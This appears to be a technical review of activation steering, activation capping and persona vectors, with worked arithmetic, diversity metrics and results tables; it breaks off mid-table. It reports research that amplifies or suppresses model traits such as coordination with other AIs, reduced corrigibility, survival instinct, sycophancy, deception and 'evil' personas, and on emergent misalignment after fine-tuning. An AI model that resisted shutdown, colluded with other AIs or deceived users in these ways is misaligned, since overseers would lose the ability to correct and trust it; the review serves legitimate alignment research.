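# Activation steering and activation capping in language models: effects on alignment and on the variety of outputs

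## How a model's internal state can be changed, and how variety in its outputs is measured

Activation steering changes how a large language model behaves by adding a fixed vector, or list of numbers, to its internal state as it produces text. It leaves the trained parameters and the user's prompt unchanged. Activation capping is a newer variant that adjusts the state only when it leaves a set range. Researchers have proposed both as ways to keep a model honest, harmless and in character, and have mostly judged them by those aims. But changing the internal state can also affect the range of a model's vocabulary, how freely it takes on other voices, and how much its stories differ from one another. Judging these effects requires knowing where in the model the change happens and how researchers measure variety.

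### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It uses the text so far to compute a probability for every token that could come next. Software picks one token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again. Nearly all current models are transformers, which are networks made of many layers that run one after another. GPT-3, for example, has 96 layers.

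*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the transformer in a way that makes steering easy to picture. The model first turns each token into a vector, its embedding. Each layer then computes something from the current vector and adds the result back. The running total, called the residual stream, is the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all the layers so far. Its final value determines the probabilities for the next token. Layers also contain attention heads, which copy information from the streams of earlier tokens into the stream of the current one.

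An activation, written h, is the list of numbers that the residual stream holds at one layer for one token. The list has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. Individual entries have no fixed meaning, because one could rotate the whole space, adjust the layers to match, and get a model that behaves identically. Researchers therefore look for meaningful directions in the space rather than individual entries.

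Layers add to the residual stream rather than overwrite it, so information stays there until a later layer deletes it. A vector that a researcher adds at layer 20 therefore reaches later layers just as an ordinary layer's output would, and attention can carry its effects to later tokens. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some components delete old content by adding its negative, so an added vector may not reach the final layer intact.

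### Directions and the basic operations

A direction is a vector v of length one. The projection of h onto v, written ⟨h,v⟩, is how far h extends along that direction. It equals the sum of the products of their corresponding entries. For example, if activations had only two entries, with h = (2, 1), and the direction v = (0.6, 0.8) corresponded to formality, then ⟨h,v⟩ would be 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2. Subtracting 2v from h leaves (0.8, −0.6), whose projection onto v is zero. The basic operations all keep this remainder and change only the multiple of v added to it.

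| Operation | Rule | Result for h = (2, 1) | New projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add a steering vector, with λ = 3 | h + λv | (3.8, 3.4) | 5 |
| Remove the component along v | h − ⟨h,v⟩v | (0.8, −0.6) | 0 |
| Hold the component between −1.5 and 1.5 | If the projection lies outside the range, move it to the nearer limit | (1.7, 0.6) | 1.5 |

Addition shifts every activation by the same amount, so text that was already formal is shifted as far as casual text. Removal erases all differences along v. Holding the component within a range leaves most activations unchanged if the range is wide. For example, h would have stayed the same if its projection had been 1.2. Activation capping is also conditional, correcting an activation only when its component passes a threshold τ.

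The multiplier λ is the steering strength, and a negative λ pushes the model away from the behaviour. When v has length one, λ alone sets the size of the push. Researchers also use steering vectors of other lengths, so the same λ can produce pushes of different sizes in different papers. *Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation* (Deshpande, Giyahchi and colleagues, 2026) reports that most studies intervene on the residual stream, some at a single layer and others at every layer, and alter either the last few tokens or all of them. Its own experiments added λv at the last token at every step until the response ended.

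### Concepts as directions

Steering can work as intended only if a direction in the model's activations can represent a concept such as honesty or formality, an assumption called the linear representation hypothesis. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, found at least three meanings of the phrase in use. The first is that differences between words are parallel when they reflect the same concept, so the step from "king" to "queen" has the same direction as the step from "man" to "woman". The second, about measurement, is that a weighted sum of an activation's entries predicts a concept, such as whether the output will be in French. The third, about intervention, is that adding a vector changes one concept and leaves others alone, as when an English-to-French vector switches only the language. Adding a steering vector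 relies on the intervention claim, and capping also relies on the measurement claim because it uses the activation's projection onto the direction to determine whether to intervene.

Park and colleagues proved that these meanings connect, and found directions for a variety of concepts in the seven-billion-parameter version of LLaMA-2. They also proved that adding a concept's direction to the vector that represents the context raises the probability of that concept without changing the probability of any concept that can vary independently of it. The proof assumes that the direction is defined by pairs of contexts that differ in the target concept and in nothing independent of it, a condition that ordinary pairs of prompts rarely meet.

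The projection arithmetic above treats the remainder (0.8, −0.6) as unrelated to formality because it is at a right angle to v. But training does not determine such angles, since stretching the space of context vectors and compensating in the space of word vectors can change them without changing the model's predictions at all. Park and colleagues therefore proposed a different way of multiplying vectors, based on how the model's word vectors vary together, that puts independent concepts at right angles. The rules in the table use ordinary multiplication, so removing or capping one concept may also remove part of another.

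A later paper, *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026), treats the assumption as a family of hypotheses rather than a single claim. In *Do You CARE to Generalize?*, Karlekar, Shi and colleagues (2026) report that a direction learned in one context often fails in another, such as a new style of prompt.

### Prompting and further training

Prompting is the simplest alternative to steering. A user who wants formal prose can ask for it, and the request affects the activations only through the model's normal processing of its input. Prompting needs no access to the model's internals, but it depends on the model's ability and tendency to follow the instruction.

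Further training changes the model's parameters, or weights, and so affects every later use. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) describes the usual methods. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers train the model to reproduce target responses. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they first fit a reward model to people's preferences between responses, then train the language model to score well on it, with a penalty for differing too much from the starting model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) has the same goal but fits the language model to the preference data without a separate reward model.

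Steering falls between prompting and training. It requires access to the activations and usually contrasting examples to estimate v, but an operator can change λ from one request to the next or switch the vector off. The distinction between steering and training is not sharp. For example, Schapiro, Park and colleagues (2026), in *CreativityNeuro*, multiply selected weights by a constant, which edits the model itself without gradient-based training.

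### Variety within a response and across responses

Deshpande and colleagues measure both sample-level diversity, which is variety of wording within one response, and set-level diversity, which is variety across many responses. A model's outputs can score high on one and low on the other.

Their sample-level score is a version of MTLD, the measure of textual lexical diversity. It is based on the number of distinct words divided by the total number of words so far, counting from the first word. This ratio starts at 1 and falls as words recur. When it reaches a cut-off, conventionally 0.72, the segment ends and the count restarts with the next word. The score is the average segment length, so a text that averages 90 words per segment scores as more varied than one that averages 50.

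For set-level diversity, Deshpande and colleagues take two scores from *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* (2024). The compression ratio starts from all the responses joined into one file:

compression ratio = size of the original file ÷ size of the compressed file

Compression software such as gzip saves space by replacing repeated strings with short references, so a high compression ratio means repetitive text. The other score uses n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words. It is the sum, for n from 1 to 4, of the number of distinct n-grams in the joined text divided by the total number of n-grams. The maximum is 4, for a text that never repeats a word.

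If a model writes the same richly worded story ten times, the average MTLD of the ten copies is as high as that of the single story. When the copies are joined into one file, almost no four-word run is new after the first copy, so the share of distinct four-word runs falls to about a tenth of its value for the single story. The compression ratio rises almost tenfold, because the uncompressed file is ten times as long while the compressed file is barely larger. Average MTLD therefore misses repetition across outputs, which the other two measures detect.

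Length distorts the set-level scores, because longer texts have to reuse more common words and phrases. In the news data behind *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity*, full articles had a compression ratio of 2.62 and an n-gram score of 2.64, while summaries of them had 2.28 and 3.16. People wrote both, but the articles, which were nearly nine times as long, scored as less diverse on both measures. MTLD is much less sensitive to length because it averages over segments. For the other scores, the standard remedy is to cut all texts to the same length, which Deshpande and colleagues use as a partial fix. If a steering vector changes the length of responses, an uncorrected comparison may mostly measure that change.

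A model that repeats the same phrase over and over raises the compression ratio of the joined file, and so appears less diverse, even if its responses have nothing in common with each other. A string of random words, by contrast, scores as highly diverse on every measure described so far. Diversity scores therefore mean little without a separate score for coherence, which measures whether the text is fluent and makes sense as a whole.

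These counts also don't detect paraphrase. To measure variety of meaning, researchers use a separate model to turn each response into a vector, called a sentence embedding, and then average the similarity between pairs of responses. Two stories with the same plot but no shared sentences would be rated similar by this method, even though they would be rated varied using gzip.

### Tests from creativity research

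Psychologists have their own instruments for divergent thinking, the ability to produce many different solutions to an open problem, and researchers now give them to language models. In the Divergent Association Task, the participant names ten words that are as different from each other in meaning as possible. The scorer keeps the first seven valid words and looks up a vector for each in a standard table of word embeddings. The score is

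DAT = 100 × the average of (1 − cosine similarity) over all pairs of words,

where cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. Seven words give 21 pairs. Schapiro and colleagues compare models with a reference group of 9,297 people, whose mean was 78.26 with a standard deviation of 6.73. Earlier work had already put language models above the 90th percentile of human scores.

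In the Alternative Uses Test, test-takers name creative uses for a common object such as a brick, a paperclip or a fork. No formula can score the answers, so Schapiro and colleagues had people rate each use for originality, surprise and utility on sliders from 0 to 100, then rescaled the ratings to account for differences in how raters used the sliders. Rating utility separately matters because original uses are often impractical.

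Neither test measures set-level diversity, which is how much a model's responses differ from one another. A model that gave the same ten unrelated words on every attempt would earn an excellent score on the Divergent Association Task each time, even though a user would get nothing new after the first list.

### Narrowing by post-training

Post-training is the training that turns a general text predictor into an assistant, and it tends to make outputs more alike. Kirk and colleagues reported in 2023 that RLHF reduced variety both among responses to one prompt and across prompts. The mathematics of reward training gives one reason. In the ideal solution that Dierking and colleagues set out, the trained model's probability for a response y is proportional to

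(starting probability of y) × exp(β × reward of y),

where a larger β means a weaker pull toward the starting model. Suppose two endings for a story begin with equal odds and the reward model prefers one by a margin of 0.1. At β = 10 the odds become 2.7 to 1, and at β = 50 they become 148 to 1. A slight preference turns into near-certainty.

Training can also make prompting less effective at recovering views that a model no longer favours. Dierking and colleagues trained models toward one side of cultural-value disagreements, such as individualism against collectivism. The models came to favour that side by default and became worse at taking the other side when prompted to. In most of these failures, they could no longer identify which answer expressed the requested view. This one-sided training is harsher than the mixture that commercial developers use, so the experiment demonstrates a mechanism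 but does not estimate the size of its effect in deployed models.

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, measured the narrowing in Olmo 3, an open model whose developers released a copy after every training stage. They drew 16 responses to each prompt on 15 tasks and compared them by sentence embeddings. The two finished assistants retained 38% and 34% of the base model's variety. On creative-writing prompts, 16 stories from the base model amounted to about 6.9 distinct ones, and 16 from either assistant to about 2.6. An LLM judge, a language model used as a grader, preferred the assistants' stories to the base model's in more than 97% of comparisons. Variety of wording, however, increased. For one assistant, a normalised count of distinct n-grams on these prompts rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while the average distance in meaning fell from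 0.54 to 0.20. The assistant was telling similar stories in more varied words, which is a reason to be cautious about any steering study that measures only variety of wording.

*I've Seen How This Goes* (2026) reports that diversity falls at each stage of post-training for OLMo-2-7B, one of the models that Deshpande and colleagues steer.

The best-known evidence that finished models give similar responses comes from *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025), which tested 25 models on 100 open-ended requests, giving each model each request 50 times. In 79% of cases, the average similarity between one model's responses to a request exceeded 0.8. Responses from different models were nearly as similar, at 0.71 to 0.82. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object that such figures need a fair comparison, because responses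 to the same prompt share a topic and a format. Even pairs that expressed different ideas exceeded 0.8 in 20% to 32% of cases. Pairs in the original study did so two to three times as often, so some effect remains, but nobody collected human answers to the same requests. Schaeffer and colleagues accept that outputs cluster. When they asked 15 models for a metaphor about time, 80.5% of the responses compared it to a river.

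Researchers disagree about whether anything short of retraining can restore the lost variety. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that run-time changes alone cannot, but the change they examined most closely was switching off the model's written reasoning. Schaeffer and colleagues found that prompting reliably raised measured diversity. The rarer metaphors in their data already appear under the plain request, so a run-time intervention has something to amplify. Steering is also a run-time intervention, and an experiment that uses a finished assistant as its unsteered control starts from the narrowed outputs. If the Olmo 3 figures are typical, a steered model could match that control's variety and still produce stories with less than half the variety of the base model's.

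## The first steering vectors: from paired prompts to contrastive activation addition

Some early methods for steering a language model used gradient descent, the gradual optimisation also used in training, to find each vector. In 2023 researchers showed that they could instead run a model on contrasting texts, record its activations and use the difference as the steering vector. Many later experiments, including those on persona vectors, start from this calculation. It works well on average for many behaviours, but its reliability varies a great deal.

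### One pair of prompts

Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) introduced Activation Addition in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*. The method needs only two short prompts that differ in the property of interest, such as "Love" and "Hate". The researchers pad the prompts to the same number of tokens, run the model on each, and subtract one prompt's residual stream activations at one layer from the other's. They multiply the difference by a coefficient λ, add it to the activations of the user's prompt at that layer, starting from the first token, and let the model continue as usual.

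GPT-2-XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, continued the words "I hate you because" with an insult. With the "Love" minus "Hate" vector added, it continued "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever". When Turner and colleagues used "Love" with an empty prompt as its opposite, the output was still hostile. The contrast matters because a raw activation holds much besides the concept, and subtracting the activation of a similar prompt cancels what the two have in common.

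The method was good at changing topics. With a wedding vector at the best layer, more than 90% of completions contained wedding-related words, against about 2% without it. At λ = 100, the sentences became incoherent. A vector meant to make the model scream after every mention of a goose produced only disjointed text. The researchers tried various prompt pairs and printed the most compelling of three completions, so these examples show what the method can do more than how often it succeeds.

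In their larger tests, steering had the intended effect but also raised disfluency, measured as perplexity, or how badly another language model predicts the text. On 1,000 prompts that tend to draw out offensive text, the vector lowered the average toxicity score of OPT, a model with 6.7 billion parameters, from 0.134 to 0.112, while disfluency rose from 8.9 to 13.8. When LLaMA-3-8B had to continue a negative film review in a positive tone, steering raised its success rate from 42% to 67% and its disfluency from 6.1 to 15.2. Perplexity rises when prose is garbled, but also when it is unusual and good, so it is a poor guide to how steering affects creative writing.

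The wedding vector barely changed how accurately GPT-2-XL completed factual sentences or how well it predicted text unrelated to weddings. Putting the word "weddings" in front of that unrelated text, instead of adding the vector, raised perplexity by 13%.

### Averaging over many pairs

A vector from a single pair also reflects accidents of wording. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, reduced this noise by averaging over hundreds of pairs. Each pair consists of the same two-option question, followed once by the letter of the answer that displays the behaviour and once by the letter of the other answer. The researchers record the activation at the letter and compute

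v = the average, over all pairs, of (h for the answer that displays the behaviour − h for the other answer).

Suppose activations had only two entries. If the positive activations in two pairs are (3, 1) and (5, 2), and the negative ones are (1, 1) and (2, 0), the differences are (2, 0) and (3, 2). Their average is v = (2.5, 1). Subtracting the average negative activation, (1.5, 0.5), from the average positive one, (4, 1.5), gives the same result, which is why researchers call this the difference-of-means method. Adding λv to an activation of (1, 1) gives (2.25, 1.5) when λ = 0.5 and (−0.25, 0.5) when λ = −0.5.

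Vectors computed this way differ in length, so Panickssery and colleagues rescaled them to a common length before multiplying by λ. They added the vector at every token after the user's prompt, whereas Activation Addition had altered only the first few positions.

An average is sensitive to bad examples. *Understanding and Mitigating Dataset Corruption in LLM Steering* (2026) describes tests in which examples of one behaviour contaminated the data for another. Contamination can change both the direction and the length of the vector, and a wrong length can impair steering even when the direction is right. The Lee–Valiant estimator, a more robust kind of average, stayed close to the vector computed from clean data until about 40% of the data was corrupt.

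### Results on Llama 2

Panickssery and colleagues tested the method on the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 Chat, which Meta had trained with human feedback. They built vectors for seven behaviours, using 290 to 1,000 pairs for each, and kept 50 other questions per behaviour for testing. Steering had its largest effect at layer 13 in the smaller model and usually at layer 14 or 15 in the larger.

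The table gives their results for the smaller model at layer 13. The multiple-choice score is the average probability of the answer that matches the behaviour. For open-ended questions, GPT-4 rated each reply from 0 to 10 for how much of the behaviour it displayed.

| Behaviour | Multiple choice, λ = −1 / 0 / +1 | Open-ended, λ = −1 / 0 / +1 |
|---|---|---|
| Coordination with other AIs | 0.15 / 0.30 / 0.75 | 0.58 / 0.26 / 0.94 |
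| Corrigibility (accepting correction) | 0.20 / 0.64 / 0.91 | 2.30 / 2.82 / 4.70 |
| Hallucination | 0.39 / 0.81 / 0.90 | 2.60 / 3.28 / 3.84 |
| Myopic reward (preferring quick gains) | 0.40 / 0.75 / 0.73 | 0.20 / 1.65 / 4.38 |
| "Survival instinct" (scored for accepting shutdown) | 0.27 / 0.34 / 0.62 | 4.28 / 4.75 / 5.66 |
| Sycophancy | 0.54 / 0.69 / 0.62 | 0.26 / 0.58 / 1.26 |
| Refusal | 0.42 / 0.74 / 0.89 | 4.60 / 4.62 / 4.62 |

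Panickssery and colleagues concluded that the method steers all seven behaviours. Most of their results support this, but the exceptions matter for alignment. Adding the sycophancy vector made the model less likely to choose the sycophantic answer, although its free-form replies became somewhat more sycophantic. The refusal vector worked on multiple-choice questions but had no measurable effect on open-ended refusals. Subtracting the coordination vector raised the open-ended score when it should have lowered it. Multiple-choice results are therefore weak evidence about the text a model will write.

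Steering could also add to the effect of a system prompt (standing instructions placed before the conversation). In the 13-billion-parameter model, the corrigibility score rose from 0.57 to 0.79 with the prompt alone, to 0.83 with the vector alone, and to 0.93 with both. For myopic reward, the score was higher with the prompt alone (0.81) than with the vector alone (0.66).

To check general knowledge, the researchers used 570 questions from MMLU, a test that covers 57 academic subjects. They cut each question to two options, so guessing would score 0.5. The unsteered model gave the correct answer an average probability of 0.63. With steering, the average ranged from 0.57 to 0.65, which the researchers judged insignificant. But the fall to 0.57, which happened when they subtracted the hallucination vector, removed nearly half of the model's margin over chance. They also found that larger values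 of λ degraded open-ended text, so they limited its range. They did not measure how varied the replies were.

### Golden Gate Claude and feature steering

Contrastive activation addition requires somebody to choose a behaviour and supply examples of it. In 2024 Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, obtained directions without labelled examples. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained a sparse autoencoder on activations from the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. This is a small network that approximates each activation as a weighted sum of directions from a large dictionary:

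h ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Here b is a constant vector, each d is a direction called a feature, and each f is how active that feature is on the current token. A penalty during training keeps most of the f values at zero. The largest dictionary had about 34 million features, and on average fewer than 300 were active per token. The researchers worked out what a feature represents by looking at the text that activates it most. One feature responded most strongly to mentions and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge.

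Anthropic then changed the model's behaviour by "clamping" features, which means fixing them at artificially high or low values (UCSF NeuroAI Lab, *Interpreting LLMs by Anthropic*, 2024). If a feature has value f and direction d, clamping it to c changes the activation by (c − f)d. This change is smaller when f is already close to c, whereas a steering vector adds the same amount each time. A clamp acts on every token, unlike an activation cap.

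For 24 hours in May 2024, the public could talk to a version of the model with the bridge feature turned up. According to Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude*, it would suggest spending $10 on the bridge toll, and when asked for a love story, it would write about a car that longed to cross the bridge on a foggy day. The programmer Simon Willison asked it to name a pet pelican and reported in *Golden Gate Claude* (Willison, 2024) that its first suggestion was "Golden Gate". The love story is fairly inventive on its own, but if most replies return to the bridge, ten stories from this model will have much more in common than ten from the ordinary one. The demonstration did not measure diversity across replies.

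The bridge feature may also be less specific to the bridge than its name suggests. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a critical commentary, accepts that the feature corresponds to the bridge at very high activation. But a typical text that activates the feature was irrelevant to the bridge, according to Anthropic's own automated ratings. A result at an extreme setting therefore does not establish what moderate values of the feature mean, and any method that uses the projection to determine whether to intervene depends on those moderate values.

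Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (October 2024) followed the demonstration with a quantitative test of 29 features related to social bias and political ideology. The researchers added a constant along each feature's direction instead of clamping the feature, and tried strengths from −20 to 20. Between −5 and 5, accuracy on MMLU and on a set of medical questions fell relatively little for all 29 features. Outside that range it fell sharply, in some cases until the model was unusable. The −5 to 5 range is specific to one model and one way of scaling features, so it does not carry over to λ in other studies.

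Within the range, steering often changed the intended behaviour. Raising a feature for anti-abortion views from −5 to 5 increased anti-abortion answers by 50%. It also increased anti-immigration answers by about 22%, while the immigration feature changed them by only 4%. Steering with a feature that responded to discussions of gender bias increased the gender-bias score by 10% and the age-bias score by 13%. Two features, for neutrality and for considering multiple perspectives, reduced bias in all nine categories of a standard test.

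Anthropic concluded that the text that activates a feature does not reliably predict what the feature does when amplified. Its estimates were noisy, with ten sampled answers per question. All the tests were multiple-choice, so they cannot show whether the apparently safe steering range is also safe for prose style or variety. In a limited comparison, prompting had side effects similar in size to those of steering.

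### Behaviours and prompts that do not respond

An average over 50 questions can hide prompts on which steering backfires. *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (Tan, Chanin and colleagues, 2024) examined 40 datasets prompt by prompt and counted a prompt as "anti-steerable" if adding the vector moved the model away from the intended behaviour. Some behaviours responded poorly overall, and others responded well on average but varied widely from prompt to prompt. This variation was somewhat similar across models, so part of the problem lies in the datasets or the behaviours rather than in any one model.

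The effect of a fixed addition varies partly because the addition does not adjust for how much of the behaviour is already present, a limitation that *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) identifies in contrastive activation addition. Suppose two prompts produce projections of −3 and 2 along the refusal direction. Adding 3 units moves them to 0 and 5, so the same λ may leave the model near the point of refusal on one prompt and far past it on the other.

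In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) compared steering with prompting on 50 behaviours. They computed difference-of-means vectors at layer 15 of Llama 3.1 8B, tried strengths from 1 to 20, and had GPT-4.1 grade the replies from 0 to 100. As the strength increased, expression of the target trait rose and then fell, while coherence and relevance fell throughout.

| Category | Trait score, steering | Trait score, prompting the same model |
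|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misaligned behaviours, such as deception | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Persona archetypes, such as a pirate | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Bas and Novak infer that steering can shift a disposition the model already has but cannot supply the knowledge that a particular identity requires. If so, a vector is a poor substitute for a prompt when a user wants the model to play a specific character. Their evidence is mixed, though. When they compared peak scores across steering strengths, persona archetypes were among the best categories, while personality traits and misaligned behaviours peaked lower, nearly the reverse of the order in the table. They also steered at only one layer, and other behaviours may respond better at a different layer.

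Steered outputs were much less coherent than prompted ones, averaging 49 against about 88, and much less relevant to the question, averaging 44 against roughly 80. These averages cover all trials, apparently including steering strengths well past the peak, so they probably overstate the loss at a carefully chosen λ.

Related methods have similar trouble on new models. In *Steering off Course*, Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) tested three methods other than contrastive activation addition on up to 36 models from 14 families. One, DoLa, compares the token probabilities at the final layer with those at an earlier layer to favour factual answers. It clearly helped the original Llama, on which its inventors had tested it, but did little for most other models.

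The other two methods compress worked examples of a task, such as naming a country's capital, into a vector that should make the model perform the task without seeing the examples. Da Silva and colleagues compared the result with the model's accuracy when the prompt contained five examples. Function vectors, which combine the average outputs of selected attention heads, reached 90% of that accuracy in only 20% of model–task combinations at default settings, and in 52% after an extensive search over settings. Task vectors, which replace an activation, reached it in 35%. The tasks have definite right answers, so the results are of little use for judging how well steering changes tone or character. They show that success on a handful of models is weak evidence that a method works in general.

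### Reliability in 2026

*Probabilistic Concept-Aware Steering for Trustworthy LLM Inference* (2026) reports that about a quarter of the prompts tested resist steering at standard strengths. A steering strength (λ) of 8 shifted the model's preference between answers on almost all of them, but the text often became incoherent or wandered off topic. In *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026), results generally varied more between steering vectors than between prompts.

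Small changes in the input can also weaken a vector that worked before. *FaithSteer-BENCH* (2026) chooses the steering strength on ordinary inputs, then keeps it fixed while adding interfering instructions, shifting the type of data or rewriting the input in base64, which preserves the content but changes its form. Steering often became weaker or less stable, even though the goal was the same.

Refusal is an encouraging exception. In *Genesis Steering* (2026), vectors built from 256 selected examples scored 0.979 out of 1 for steerability on the model Tülu-3-8B, and under 2% of cases produced degenerate output. The method ranks examples by how likely they are to have been in the model's training data. But vectors built from the lowest-ranked examples scored 0.973, a difference within the margin of error, so the choice of examples hardly mattered on this model.

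Researchers can partly predict which behaviours will respond to steering. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2026) tested contrastive activation addition on 36 datasets with Llama 2 7B Chat. Steering was more reliable when the differences from individual pairs pointed in similar directions, and when positive and negative activations separated cleanly along the vector. In the worked example above, the two differences agree closely, with cosine similarities of 0.93 and 0.98 to the final vector. If the pairs disagree, their average may match none of them well. Braun takes these results to mean that steering fails when a single direction poorly approximates how the model represents the behaviour. Rewording the training prompts produced vectors with different directions but similar overall performance, so better wording alone is unlikely to fix unreliable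 steering.

Braun measured how consistent the gap between positive and negative examples was, whereas Bas and Novak measured its size. This may explain why Bas and Novak, unlike Braun, found no relationship between separation and success across their 50 behaviours (a correlation of −0.05). A large average difference is of little use if the individual pairs point in different directions. For learned features, *Look Before You Steer* (2026) also reports that geometry predicts steerability, which it measures by the strength needed to raise the refusal rate by ten percentage points.

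So far, researchers have been able to predict how well steering works for whole behaviours, but not for single prompts. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026) cites a test by Gao and colleagues in which the similarity of difference vectors had almost no correlation (−0.03) with the effect of steering on individual examples. An operator can therefore screen out behaviours that are likely to steer badly, but must still check the output to see whether the vector worked on a particular request.

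## Persona vectors: steering a model after training and during it

Contrastive activation addition requires someone to collect hundreds of paired answers for every behaviour. In 2025 Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and colleagues, working in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, automated that step. Their procedure takes a trait and a short description of it and produces a "persona vector". They subtracted this vector from a model's activations after fine-tuning to correct the model, and added it during fine-tuning to prevent the model from acquiring the trait. Adding it during training preserved more general knowledge than subtracting it afterwards, although later tests found side effects that a knowledge benchmark would not detect.

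### From a description to a vector

Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) mainly studies evil, sycophancy and hallucination, but also covers politeness, apathy, humour and optimism. The experiments use two small, open models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

The software turns the description into contrasting system prompts, such as one telling the model to be evil and another telling it to be helpful. The model answers the same questions under both. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) followed the same protocol with 20 questions and five phrasings of each instruction. An LLM judge scores every response from 0 to 100 for the trait and, separately, for coherence. The software keeps only responses that pass on both, so that a refusal to play the evil role doesn't count as an example of evil.

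The last step, as in contrastive activation addition, subtracts the mean activation for responses that display the opposite of the trait from the mean for responses that display the trait. It averages activations over all the tokens of a response the model wrote, instead of using the activation at a single answer letter, so the vector reflects how the model writes when it displays the trait, and not only which option it picks. Adding the evil vector made the models talk about unethical acts, and adding the hallucination vector made them invent information.

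Moskvoretskii and colleagues repeated the extraction on copies of OLMo 3 7B saved during its initial training on general text. These copies don't follow system prompts, so the researchers instead described a character ("Alex operates with intent to cause harm") and asked what Alex would do. Vectors from a copy 0.22% of the way through this training could steer the finished assistant. Results were similar for a second model, Apertus 8B.

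The earliest vectors had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with those from the end of this training, so very different directions can raise the same trait score. Different ways of eliciting a trait also gave vectors that all worked but brought out different aspects of it. A persona vector is therefore probably not the only usable direction for its trait.

### Predicting what training will do

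In Anthropic's tests, the projection of an activation onto a persona vector rose before the model began a response in which it would display the trait, so the projection can serve as a warning. The same measurement can help identify training data that would strengthen a trait. The researchers used activations to estimate how much each sample from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a large collection of real conversations with language models, would strengthen a trait. They then fine-tuned models on the samples with the highest estimates, the lowest estimates, or a random selection. Models trained on high-scoring samples displayed the trait more than those trained on random samples, and models trained on low-scoring samples typically displayed it less.

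This held even after another language model had removed the samples that openly displayed the trait. Some of the remaining samples looked harmless to human readers, such as answers to vague questions, which promoted hallucination.

### Why adding an unwanted trait can prevent it

Fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, can make a model behave badly on unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment. The Anthropic researchers built datasets that caused such changes, including one of wrong answers to mathematics problems. Models trained on that dataset became more evil, more sycophantic and more prone to hallucinate.

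Subtracting the persona vector after fine-tuning reversed the change but lowered MMLU scores. Preventative steering instead adds the vector to the activations throughout fine-tuning and removes it when training ends. Anthropic compares this to a vaccine. The added vector already supplies the shift that the bad data would otherwise produce, so training puts less pressure on the weights to learn it.

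As a simplified example, suppose the model fits a bad training response best when its projection onto the trait direction is 4, and its current projection is 1. Ordinary fine-tuning changes the weights until the projection has risen by 3. If the researchers add those 3 units with a steering vector during training, the model fits the response without that change, and its projection returns to 1 once they remove the vector. If they add 5 units, training changes the weights to lower the projection by 2, so it ends at −1 after the vector is removed, below where it began.

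Subtracting 3 units after ordinary fine-tuning would also bring this activation from 4 back to 1. But it would move an activation unrelated to the trait from 0 to −3, a value that later layers may rarely have received in training. This is one plausible reason why steering after training reduces the model's abilities more than steering during it.

Evidence from prompting supports this explanation. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, measured how a prompt that asks for sycophancy changes the activations of Llama-3.2-3B. It changed them strongly at some tokens and barely at others, whereas a constant steering vector changes all of them equally. They therefore trained a small function to imitate the prompt's effect:

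new activation = h + λ × max(0, ⟨h,w⟩ + b) × v,

where training sets w, b and v. When ⟨h,w⟩ + b is negative, the activation stays as it was. This method did better than constant vectors, especially among highly coherent responses, and compared favourably with prompting on a persona benchmark. Some of the damage from steering a finished model may thus come from applying the vector everywhere, and better-targeted steering could avoid it.

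### Learning facts without learning to invent them

Chen and Arditi (2025) provide the clearest direct comparison in *Follow up experiments on preventative steering*. They taught Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct 1,000 facts from after its training cutoff, each in 20 different question-and-answer conversations. A model's earlier training gives it no basis for stating either new facts or fabrications, so teaching it new facts may also teach it to make things up.

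The model answered about 6% of questions on the new facts correctly before fine-tuning and 93% after ordinary fine-tuning. Chen and Arditi then looked for the steering strength that returned hallucination to its original score of about 20 out of 100. Subtracting the vector after training required λ = 2.0, cut accuracy on the new facts to 37%, and substantially lowered MMLU scores. Adding the vector during training, called preventative steering, required λ = 1.25, left accuracy at 79%, and kept MMLU scores intact. Chen and Arditi call the loss of new facts under preventative steering slight, but 14 percentage points matters when the purpose of fine-tuning is to teach a model facts.

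Chen and Arditi also tried preventative steering on data that needed no correction, namely accurate medical answers and answers the model had generated itself. MMLU barely changed. Sycophancy and hallucination fell from their ordinary levels to about zero, as expected from the example with 5 units. A lower hallucination score is usually good, but a model could also get one by declining to answer more often, and they did not report how often it declined.

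### Independent tests

Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, tested preventative steering with an evil vector at λ = 5. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on four kinds of subtly harmful data. The table gives the percentage of misaligned answers to general questions, then to questions from the same field as the training data.

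| Training data | General questions, ordinary → preventative | Same field, ordinary → preventative |
|---|---|---|
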